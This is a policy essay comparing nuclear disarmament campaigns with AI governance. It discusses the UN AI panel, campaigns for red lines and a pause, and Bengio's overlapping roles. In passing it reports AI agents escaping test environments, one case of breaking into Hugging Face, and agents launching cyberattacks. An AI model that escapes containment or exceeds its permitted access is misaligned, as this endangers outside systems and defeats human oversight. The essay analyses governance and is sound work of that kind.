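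In July 2017, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to allow them on their territory, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty came into force in January 2021. It now has 75 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons.

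All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* quotes Melissa Parke of ICAN arguing that the conference had influenced them anyway. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had expanded compensation for the victims of its own. The timing suggests a link, but veterans in both countries had campaigned for years, and neither government gave up a weapon. The conference also asked nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control, because they might build AI into command and early-warning systems.

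The two camps disagreed about deterrence, not the humanitarian evidence. The nuclear powers hardly deny that a nuclear war would be catastrophic, but they argue that the threat of catastrophe prevents one. As an invented example, suppose a nuclear government has a 0.9 chance of accepting the evidence and a 0.02 chance of feeling enough pressure to disarm. If disarmament requires both and they are independent, its chance is 0.018. Making the government certain to accept the evidence would raise that only to 0.02, while adding ten percentage points to the chance of sufficient pressure would raise it to 0.108. ICAN had succeeded mainly with governments that had no nuclear weapons.

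### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

Even a neutral study can meet resistance from the governments it concerns. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a 21-member scientific panel to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war. Ireland and New Zealand introduced the resolution on behalf of 48 countries, according to *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations*, from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Only France, Russia and Britain voted against it. China voted in favour, while the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that France and Britain also tried and failed to persuade their NATO allies to oppose it.

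The panel is charged with drawing conclusions about the effects of nuclear war and identifying gaps in research. The UN last made a broad study of this kind in 1988, when the argument over nuclear winter was still fresh, and the new panel will have to address the unsettled question of how soot from burning cities would affect the climate. It first met in September 2025, consulted governments and civil society groups in New York in April 2026, and scheduled a session in Geneva for September 2026. Its report is due at the General Assembly in 2027.

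One deputy chair of the UN panel on nuclear war is Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki. At the first meeting he told reporters that he hoped to influence nuclear states "through the power of science", and that abolishing nuclear weapons would be impossible unless countries abandoned nuclear deterrence (The Nation Thailand, *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, 2025). Few people know more about the effects of radiation on survivors. But his second remark is about policy, and the three governments that voted against the panel can quote it if they dislike the findings, even though the other twenty members and the quality of the calculations will matter more.

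### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments built and tested nuclear weapons and decided whether to stop, so campaigners knew whom to press. Private companies build most advanced AI, so governments would have to restrain companies rather than themselves. This may be easier politically, because a government can regulate a company without giving up its own weapons. But governments that see AI as a source of military and economic power may be almost as reluctant to restrict it as if they owned it. A treaty between governments would also work only if each could control its own companies.

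Atmospheric nuclear tests were also easy to detect, because their debris crossed borders and any country with suitable instruments could collect it. Training a powerful AI system leaves no comparable trace for other countries to collect. To verify a pause in AI development, inspectors would probably need access to data centres or information about computer chips, so a pause is more like the complete test ban that governments failed to agree on in 1963 than the partial ban they signed.

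The St Louis committee's restraint was effective because it had measurements. It could publish the amount of strontium-90 in a tooth without recommending anything, and parents could work out for themselves why it mattered. AI assessors can measure some harms this way, such as fraud or effects on particular jobs. For the most serious danger, that people might lose control of highly capable systems, they have laboratory experiments and arguments about future systems, but no measurement comparable to strontium-90 in teeth.

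Nuclear winter is therefore a closer parallel to those worries than fallout is, because nobody could test it directly and the estimates depended on models. Even so, Sagan's critics shared most of his physics, including the premise that smoke blocks sunlight, and could improve the estimates by adding oceans and winds. AI researchers have no agreed model of how a loss of control would unfold, so an AI equivalent of SCOPE would find it harder to narrow the range of estimates. A scientist who based a policy on a precise threshold for dangerous AI would be taking at least as large a risk as Sagan did with his warhead count.

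## How AI campaigners turn assessments into demands for pauses and red lines

The bodies that assess AI leave policy demands to campaigners, unlike Carl Sagan, who named the number of warheads he thought safe. Since 2025, several campaigns have asked for a pause, a prohibition or red lines. Some heads of AI companies have also called for slower development.

### What the campaigns ask for

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual session. Its organisers come from the French Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. They urge governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are clear, verifiable and backed by strong enforcement.

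The organisers offer examples of red lines, such as forbidding AI systems to launch nuclear weapons or to pose as human, but they don't endorse any in particular and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easy to sign. The signatories include both Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Pause AI, which wants OpenAI to stop its most important work.

Some of the example red lines would change little. The organisers note that the United States and China have already agreed to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and that all 193 UNESCO members have rejected AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Others would be hard to apply. One would bar companies from deploying systems that are more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. Scientists can measure persuasion, and the Independent International Scientific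 Panel on AI cites an experiment in which a model built to persuade moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. But governments would still have to agree on when persuasion becomes manipulation.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should not lift before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists supporters as different as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

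The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everyone who did not choose the 5% answer, which would include people with no opinion and people who would accept light regulation. The 64% figure is much better evidence of support for the statement. Tegmark also said that experts want to ban superintelligence, but Stuart Russell, one of the experts who signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

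Pause AI's proposal is older and more detailed. The group wants a treaty and an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Companies could train general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4, released in 2023, only if they could guarantee the systems were safe. Narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in scans, would be exempt. Companies passed the GPT-4 threshold long ago, so applying it now would stop nearly all work on leading models.

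In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories are unusual among campaigners because they work for the companies whose pace is in question.

Campaigners have relied on the assessments less than one might expect. The red lines call and the Statement on Superintelligence both appeared before the UN panel had any members. The first full International AI Safety Report had been available since January 2025, but neither text cites it. The red lines signatories refer to warnings from "many experts", and the institute's press release relies on its poll and the opinions of prominent people. In 2026, the UN Secretary-General most visibly used the panel's findings to demand action.

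### From "no guarantee" to a prohibition

The most useful finding for a campaigner is that science can't guarantee safety. The UN panel wrote in its report that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Bengio went further in the United Nations press release, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. A news report by Olivia Le Poidevin then presented this as a warning from the panel.

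Bengio's sentence is close to the report, in which the panel also warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But the sentence is his own summary, and a campaigner who quotes it as the agreed finding of forty experts overstates their agreement.

Even if the whole panel had written the sentence, a campaigner would need several more premises to get from it to a prohibition:

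1. Science cannot currently guarantee that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe.
2. Developers should have to show that such a technology is safe before they build it.
3. Waiting until they can show this would cost less than the danger it avoids.
4. Governments could enforce a prohibition well enough to reduce the danger.
5. Governments should therefore prohibit superintelligence until its developers can show that it is safe.

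The assessor supplies only the claim that nobody can guarantee safety. This claim is very modest, since it would hold whether the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% or 50%. In February 2026, at a session recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio said that scientists writing for policymakers should claim only what they are totally sure about. The claim easily meets this standard, but hardly any technology could pass a test that required guaranteed safety.

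The finding and the demand also differ in scope. Bengio's sentence includes harm by malicious users, whom existing systems can already help, but a prohibition on superintelligence would leave those systems on the market.

### Who has to prove what

Russell defends the burden of proof by describing the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to the people building it, has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Aircraft makers and drug companies have to show regulators that their products are safe, and the UN panel notes that AI has no equivalent system of independent testing.

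A critic would answer that drug regulators require evidence that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, not a guarantee, and let companies develop and test it before approval. The Statement on Superintelligence would forbid development itself and requires a broad scientific consensus about a system that nobody has built. That consensus may be impossible to reach without building something close to the system, and a determined minority of scientists could block it indefinitely.

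Campaigners' best reply is that a drug trial endangers only its participants, while an AI test can endanger other people too. Systems under test have already escaped their limits, and leaders of more than twenty governments cited such cases in a joint statement in September 2026. This is a good reason for strict rules on testing, but it supports a complete ban only if no testing arrangement could be made secure enough, which is a much stronger claim.

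### What delay costs

Opponents of a pause emphasise the benefits that people would lose. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was prevented from existing. The UN panel also reports large benefits. One AI system has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which helps researchers design drugs, and another has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that causes blindness.

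Campaigners can answer that both examples are specialised systems, which Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute would allow. This answers much of Andreessen's charge, but not all of it. The panel also expects benefits from AI agents that can plan and carry out long tasks, and a strict pause would delay better versions of them. Nobody knows how many lives those agents would save or how likely a catastrophe is.

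An invented example shows how much depends on these unknowns. Suppose that a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and that a ten-year prohibition would forgo 10 units of benefit. The prohibition is worth having only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% should therefore oppose it, while someone who thinks it could cut the chance from 20% to 5% should support it, even though both accept that science cannot guarantee safety.

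The length of the delay matters just as much. The Statement on Superintelligence has no end date. If scientists took thirty years to agree and the losses from the delay rose in proportion, those losses would reach 30 units, and a fall from 20% to 5% would no longer justify the prohibition.

### Whether a ban would hold

Enforcing a ban looks easier when one considers who controls the hardware rather than how many companies use AI. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. One company dominates the supply of the most advanced chips, and another dominates the supply of the machines that make them. Two governments and a few suppliers could therefore stop most of the work, which is the campaigners' strongest argument that a ban is possible.

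Critics reply that these two governments are the ones least willing to do it. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, an Albanian news report, says that Washington and Beijing have both rejected calls to slow AI development for safety. Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so a limit based on chips or training would become easier to evade. Nobody can recall models that companies have already released for download. Bengio told the February session that the world will eventually need international agreements and the technology to verify them, but that "we are far from that."

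A ban that fails could be worse than no ban if it stops careful developers and leaves the lead to careless ones. Suppose, with the same invented figures, that a ban lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% if it holds and raises it to 25% if it fails. If *h* is the chance that the ban holds, the expected gain is 15*h* − 5(1 − *h*), or 20*h* − 5 units. This exceeds the 10 units lost to the delay only if *h* is above 0.75. For someone who thinks the danger is greater, and that a ban that holds would lower it from 50% to 10%, the gain exceeds the loss if *h* is above one-third, assuming a failed ban still adds five points.

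An assessment body could reduce the uncertainty in some of these numbers, for instance by studying how well inspectors can detect a secret training run. It could not decide how much risk a society should accept in exchange for new medicines. The campaigner has to argue openly for a position on that question, and weakens the case by presenting the whole argument as a scientific conclusion.

### Why some demands are easier than others

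Some demands stay much closer to the findings than others. The table compares three of the panel's findings with demands people have made on the same subjects.

| What the UN panel reported | A demand on the same subject | What the demand adds |
|---|---|---|
| An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes | Forbid AI systems that generate sexual images of children | Very little, because almost nobody defends such images |
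| Developers set their own limits on risk, and nobody outside verifies them | Make independent testing compulsory before release | A belief that outsiders can test well enough to justify the cost |
| No scientific guarantee that AI agents will not violate instructions | Prohibit superintelligence | Views on the burden of proof, the cost of delay and enforcement |

Governments sometimes act on visible harms without waiting for an assessment or a campaign. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, told the February session that her country had passed a law requiring online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified. She warned that her counterparts in South-East Asia would lose interest if discussions of AI safety felt too theoretical. Her remark helps to explain why the red lines organisers mix well-accepted prohibitions with bolder ones. But a government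 could adopt all the well-accepted lines and still do nothing about loss of control, which worries many of the signatories most.

### The missing policy options

Bengio thinks that "scientifically grounded policy options", as he called them in February, are missing between the scientists' reports and the politicians' decisions. Scientists, economists and social scientists would work out these options together, which is almost exactly the job of Pielke's honest broker.

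Digital Watch's summary of the session credits the same idea to Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who advised on the International AI Safety Report, but in the transcript she says something different. She said the report already makes "some nods to policy" at the end of its sections, and she wanted researchers to agree on a few common ways of evaluating AI systems. She also said "we all know what needs to be done" and hoped better evidence would give politicians more courage. If she is right, governments lack will more than options, and a list of policies would not help much.

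The lack of neutral policy comparisons and the lack of political will are probably both problems. A minister who wants to act on the panel's findings has to choose between a campaigner's single demand and a company's objections to it, with no neutral comparison of a pause, compulsory testing and liability rules. Such a comparison would also be ignored by ministers who don't want to act.

The UN panel could write a neutral comparison of policy options that includes a pause. Its mandate forbids it to recommend policies, but not to describe what different policies would do, and it plans a brief on how well governance instruments work. The panel counted more than forty types of instrument and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured, so it would have little evidence to summarise. The choice of options would also be controversial. The panel's July list runs from binding laws to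 voluntary codes and doesn't mention a pause. If the members added one, opponents could accuse them of endorsing it, but campaigners can already complain that they left it out.

Government delegates to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance are better placed to ask for a study of options than to write one together, because they go there to defend national positions and two days a year is too little time for analysis.

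From 1972 to 1995, the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which studied subjects from missile defence to genetic engineering and usually set out several policies with their likely consequences instead of recommending one. Congress closed it to save money after the Republicans won control. The British and German parliaments still have smaller offices that advise them on technology. Such offices could probably compare AI policies sooner than the UN could, because they answer to one parliament and can consider one country's laws and costs. Many poorer countries have no such office and would need the UN panel or a regional body to do the work.

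Universities and think tanks could work even faster, and some already compare AI policies. But several depend on donors who also fund AI safety campaigns, so a sceptical official could dismiss their comparison as advocacy. A publicly funded options study would have a better chance of persuading the most sceptical governments.

### When company leaders ask to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment. Elon Musk also supported Amodei. But The Brussels Times' *UN chief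 calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

Company leaders' warnings are useful to campaigners because people tend to believe those who speak against their own interest. Guterres makes this argument in Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*, saying the world must take such warnings seriously when they come from "those developing the technology themselves".

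Critics deny that the leaders are speaking against their own interest. They suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. In 2023, before Amodei's essay, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind of attempting this. Altman had already asked the US Senate for a licensing system for powerful AI.

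A fixed testing cost takes up a larger share of a small developer's revenue than a large one's. If compulsory testing cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend roughly 0.1% of its annual revenue, which the UN panel put at about $47 billion. A rival with revenue of $200 million would spend 25%, which might drive it out of business. Coordination on pace raises a further suspicion, because competition law exists partly to stop leading companies from agreeing to produce less.

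Supporters can reply that the design of the rules matters more than the proposers' motives. A rule that applies only to companies spending billions on training would leave small rivals alone. A limit on how capable any system may be would also set the leaders back most, because their competitors could catch up while they waited. Opponents' motives are open to suspicion too, since a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips. A private agreement between the leading companies deserves more suspicion, because it could preserve their lead and no outsider would control it.

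The early results in the United States give the critics some support. Later that month, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. According to NDTV Profit, the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Meta and Nvidia. An agreement that both supporters and opponents of a slowdown would sign was unlikely to require one. The companies that had asked for a slower pace ended up with voluntary controls on themselves, though Trump's opposition to AI regulation may explain this better than any plan of theirs.

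Warnings from company leaders attract attention, but campaigners who rely on them let opponents describe a pause as a scheme by the richest companies. Assessments by people with no stake in the industry are harder to dismiss in this way, which gives campaigners a reason to cite them more than they have.

### How governments responded

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 political leaders who supported it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counts 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters.

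The leaders want companies to test advanced models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

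A threshold of this kind resembles a red line but is weaker, because crossing it would lead to a meeting rather than break an agreement. The leaders did not say where the thresholds should be, ask for a pause or a prohibition, or bind themselves to anything.

The leaders moved towards the campaigners' position without adopting their demands. They cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around safeguards and broken into real systems, along with warnings from scientists and technology executives. Amodei's essay had appeared nine days earlier. The red lines campaign had spent a year asking for international limits and probably made the idea more familiar to some of these governments, but nobody can separate its influence from that of the incidents. Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту* quotes the head of The Future Society, one of the campaign's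 organisers, warning that keeping control of advanced AI will take diplomatic, political and financial effort beyond prominent statements.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. France has a separate initiative, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets. After Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in late September, Axios reported that their governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI, but neither government agreed to slow down.

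UN officials have moved closer to the campaigners' language. In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 23 November, Guterres opened a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him asking governments to develop "within the next year" a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight".

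In the same speech he cited the UN panel's finding that "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities" and continued, "Wider deployment requires stronger safeguards." The second statement is his own judgement, not the scientists' finding. It needs much less extra argument than a prohibition does, since few governments would openly defend weaker safeguards. He suggested beginning with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

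Even this request weakened during the summit. At its close, Guterres called on governments "to begin discussions" on a framework, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports, and said the aim was not to stop innovation. The organisers wanted principles and methods that each country could adapt, not a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. One reason is that many countries could not yet enforce rules. A UN official told the summit that rich countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six.

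Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and said he would urge his successor to make the subject a priority. The red lines campaigners had wanted an enforceable agreement by the same date, but governments had not reached one by late November. Even if governments meet the timetable that Guterres first proposed, the framework they adopt in November 2027 would not have to prohibit anything.

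## When the same people assess and campaign

Both co-chairs of the UN panel supported the red lines campaign before joining the panel. Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI* reports that Maria Ressa announced the campaign's call at the General Assembly in September 2025 and that Yoshua Bengio signed it. The General Assembly appointed them to the panel the following February, and they became co-chairs in March. Their support was public, so any government that minded could have objected before the vote.

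### One scientist, many roles

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and several governments rely on his advice. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) lists many of his positions, and the table adds his campaigning.

| Role | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Chair of the International AI Safety Report | Deciding its scope and choosing its writers and senior advisers; his last documented term ended on 31 March 2026 |
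| Co-chair of the UN panel | Leading an assessment that may not recommend policies |
| Member of the EU AI Act Scientific Panel | Advising on the EU's AI law |
| Chair of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's advisory group | Advising a government research body |
| Adviser to the Alignment Project | Helping to guide a British programme that funds safety research |
| Founder of LawZero, a non-profit | Research on AI that stays under human control |
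| Signatory of public calls | Asking governments for limits on AI |

Most of these roles are compatible, but he signs public calls while leading assessments whose authors promise not to make recommendations. He signed the red lines call while chairing the AI Safety Report.

Yoshua Bengio had campaigned on AI before he chaired the AI Safety Report. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Britain still chose him to chair the report that November. His campaigning evidently did him little harm with governments that already wanted an assessment, but those governments were the least likely to object to it.

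Kahl suggests, more speculatively, that appointments lead to further appointments. When Britain announced that Bengio would chair the report, it listed his seat on a UN advisory board among his credentials. Later bodies may have judged him independently or relied on the bodies that chose him first, and outsiders can't tell which.

### Two days in September 2026

On 21 September Bengio, Ressa and Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who also sits on the panel, spoke at an event on the sidelines of the General Assembly. The news agency AFP asked about Jacob Coxon, who had recently left the AI company Anthropic and claimed that the people building AI think it may wipe out humanity by 2030. All three discouraged such talk, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Barral said that investing in fear was "not that helpful". Ressa complained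 that people describe AI risk either as killer robots or as nothing much. Bengio wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and warned that if you shout, "someone else can also shout very loudly".

Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that "the dangers are real and imminent" and argued that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. He wanted developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy, and to report every security incident. He also said governments should license the most advanced AI, as they do medicines and nuclear energy, and require liability insurance. He accused a handful of companies and countries of "taking reckless risks with humanity's fate".

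The speech was less of a reversal than it looks. Although he asked for licensing, he gave no date for a catastrophe and did not mention extinction. He based his alarm on recent cases in which AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks, which he said many independent experts had validated. He also admitted that the future "remains uncertain and debated".

The word "imminent" is harder to reconcile with what he had said on the 21st. If he meant dangerous behaviour by AI agents, the word adds little, because that had already happened. If he meant catastrophe, he was extrapolating and did not tell the Council so.

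The panel's first thematic brief, dated 21 September, makes the contrast clearer. It examines the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the brief's main passages, which the table compares with the speech.

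| Subject | The panel's brief | Bengio's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible, and nobody has a reliable estimate of its likelihood | The dangers are imminent and their severity is extraordinary |
| Liability | An established way to make those responsible pay, but courts would struggle with causation, reasonable care and very large losses | Governments should require liability insurance |
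| Technical controls | No method works perfectly, so developers need several layers of protection | Developers must show that a system is safe before they train it |

The two texts' treatment of liability shows how an assessor's job differs from a campaigner's. The panel described a policy and its difficulties, while Bengio recommended one. The two jobs were formally separate, but Bengio helped lead the first and did the second within three days.

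### In what capacity he spoke

The published text of Bengio's speech doesn't mention the panel, LawZero or any other position he holds. France convened the meeting, and the day before it a French official listed him as "vice-chair of the independent scientific AI panel", according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Reuters' report of the session, carried by The Times of Israel as *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, introduced him as the panel's co-chair. So the organisers and the press presented him as a leader of the panel, although the demands he made were his own.

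A year earlier the UN had described him differently. Its summary of a September 2025 Security Council debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, identifies him as a professor at the Université de Montréal and co-president and scientific director of LawZero. He asked for government oversight of AI there too, but Britain reminded the Council that he chaired the AI Safety Report, according to the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025).

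The panel's mandate restricts its reports but does not clearly stop a co-chair from speaking for himself. However, the co-chairs also brief governments at the UN on the panel's work, so a diplomat could easily have mistaken the speech for one of those briefings. It was about the same incident as the brief and took place in the same week and the same building.

### The defence, and the disclaimer

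Bengio's defence, from the panel's press conference in July, is that scientists have to join policy debates but should do so outside the panel.

This depends on Bengio making clear which role he is speaking in, and he has often done so. When he presented the 2026 AI Safety Report, he told a reporter that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest", and Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* noted that he said this as a researcher and not as the report's chair. He drew the same distinction when asked whether scientists would learn in time to make AI reliably follow human intentions, and answered that he really didn't know. He could reasonably have said that as chair too, so he seems to apply the distinction broadly.

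The separation between these roles is harder to maintain in conversation. In July a Reuters reporter suggested that if no poor country could manage AI alone, the problem would need some broader initiative. "I didn't say it, but yeah," Bengio replied, according to the United Nations transcript. In another answer he said that "as a researcher" he was agnostic about how soon AI might start improving itself, then said that his role was to warn that it could happen and that "we're not ready". He was speaking at the launch of the panel he co-chairs, and a listener would have struggled to tell when he was speaking as a researcher and when as co-chair.

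### Whether audiences notice

In a precedent from climate science, Rajendra Pachauri, then chairman of the IPCC, said in 2009 that as chairman he could take no position on a target for carbon dioxide in the air, but that "as a human being" he fully supported 350 parts per million. Despite this clear disclaimer, campaigners for that target celebrated his statement as support from the UN's leading climate scientist.

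Critics of the UN's AI panel also mix Bengio's opinions with the panel's. In criticising a brief by forty people, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson warn against describing AI systems as if they had human intentions, but their example, the word "lying", links to a post on Bengio's personal blog. Salvaggio sees Bengio's "x-risk orientation", his concern that AI may threaten humanity's survival, in the panel's definition of AI.

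These critics have other reasons for their objections and would probably have made most of them under a different co-chair. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson complain mainly that the brief put technical fixes ahead of holding companies liable. Bengio told the Council that companies "must be held accountable" and should carry insurance, so on this point his advocacy was closer to the critics' position than the brief was.

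There is less evidence about governments. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same Security Council meeting that bodies like it should not be "establishing a global regulatory scheme". But President Trump had rejected global control of AI the day before, and the United States had voted against the panel's members in February, so the speech can't have caused either decision. An American official who wants to dismiss the panel's 2027 report could quote the speech, though none seems to have done so yet. China's ambassador, by contrast, called for better regulation and more cooperation across borders.

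None of the experiments on trust tested a scientist who campaigns and adds that he is speaking only for himself, so they don't settle the question. They suggest that conspicuous, divisive advocacy can reduce trust in the advocate's colleagues. The other 38 members of the panel therefore have some stake in how carefully their co-chairs distinguish their own advocacy from the panel's work.

### Contracts, grants and employers

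Campaigning is only one reason outsiders might doubt an assessor. Kahl is more concerned with money and appointments. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, Bengio's AI institute, without competition. The AI Safety Report needed researchers and writers who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. Officials prepared the conflicts assessment that British law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary of it, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that officials had prepared the assessment.

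The Alignment Project later awarded LawZero a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months for research led by Bengio, who sits on the project's advisory board. The government told the Lords that the board has no say in who gets grants, and the money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio. The government didn't say, when asked, what interests the advisers had declared or whether any had stood aside. The project announced its board and published its first call for proposals on the same day, so outsiders can't tell whether the advisers helped shape the call.

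Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, and describes these as "questions for the institution". He argues that each institution checks its own decision, and none has to show that it considered how the roles fit together. He doesn't discuss campaigning, but a hostile official could easily connect it to these roles. Bengio asks governments to insist on AI that is demonstrably safe, and one government pays an organisation he founded to work on making it so. He has no obvious way to profit personally from a non-profit, and the research would be worth funding whoever led it, but the official could point out the connection without having to prove bias.

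Four other members have a more familiar kind of interest because they work mainly for large American technology companies. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* names two of them, Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian aid and health. The Council on Foreign Relations says governments disagreed about much else in the panel but widely agreed on protecting it from the technology companies. It doubts that this protection will work, partly because critics have accused some of these companies of suppressing unwelcome research by their own staff.

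Barral's remark about fear is a small example. Her employer sells AI and would benefit from a calmer public, so a sceptic may discount what she said. But Bengio and Ressa, who don't work for an AI company, said much the same at the same event. People tend to suspect company employees of playing down risks and campaigners of exaggerating them. A panel that includes both may produce a balanced report, but readers can judge the balance only if they know each member's interests.

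On 25 September, two days after the speech, Ahmed (2026) reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it assesses. The headline, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, summarises the UN's reply but doesn't make clear whether officials conceded that anyone's judgement had suffered, or only that members had declared interests which the UN then managed. The second would be routine under the panel's rules. The UN could settle the question by publishing the declarations, which it collects but keeps confidential.

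### An academy asked to declare an emergency

Bengio has kept his demands out of the panel's reports. In the same month, other scientists asked their institution to take a public position. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, the British academy of science, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. According to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026), they expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and urged the Society to declare it an emergency. By the next day almost 200 researchers had signed. The original 42 were a little over 2% of the Society's roughly 1,800 fellows and foreign members.

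The mathematician Ben Green explained their reasoning in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026). He writes that people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype from the companies that sell it, but that mathematicians can see the speed of progress for themselves, and "we should make this point loudly". Five days later Bengio warned against shouting, though the mathematicians would answer that they had nothing to sell.

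The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of its signatories has "any significant involvement with AI companies". Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the AI industry. He published Green's explanation on his own blog instead.

The signatories are independent of the companies, but they aren't experts on everything they fear. Mathematicians can judge very well how good AI is at mathematics. But whether the same progress threatens civilisation depends on biology, computer security, politics and much else, subjects in which they know little more than other educated people do.

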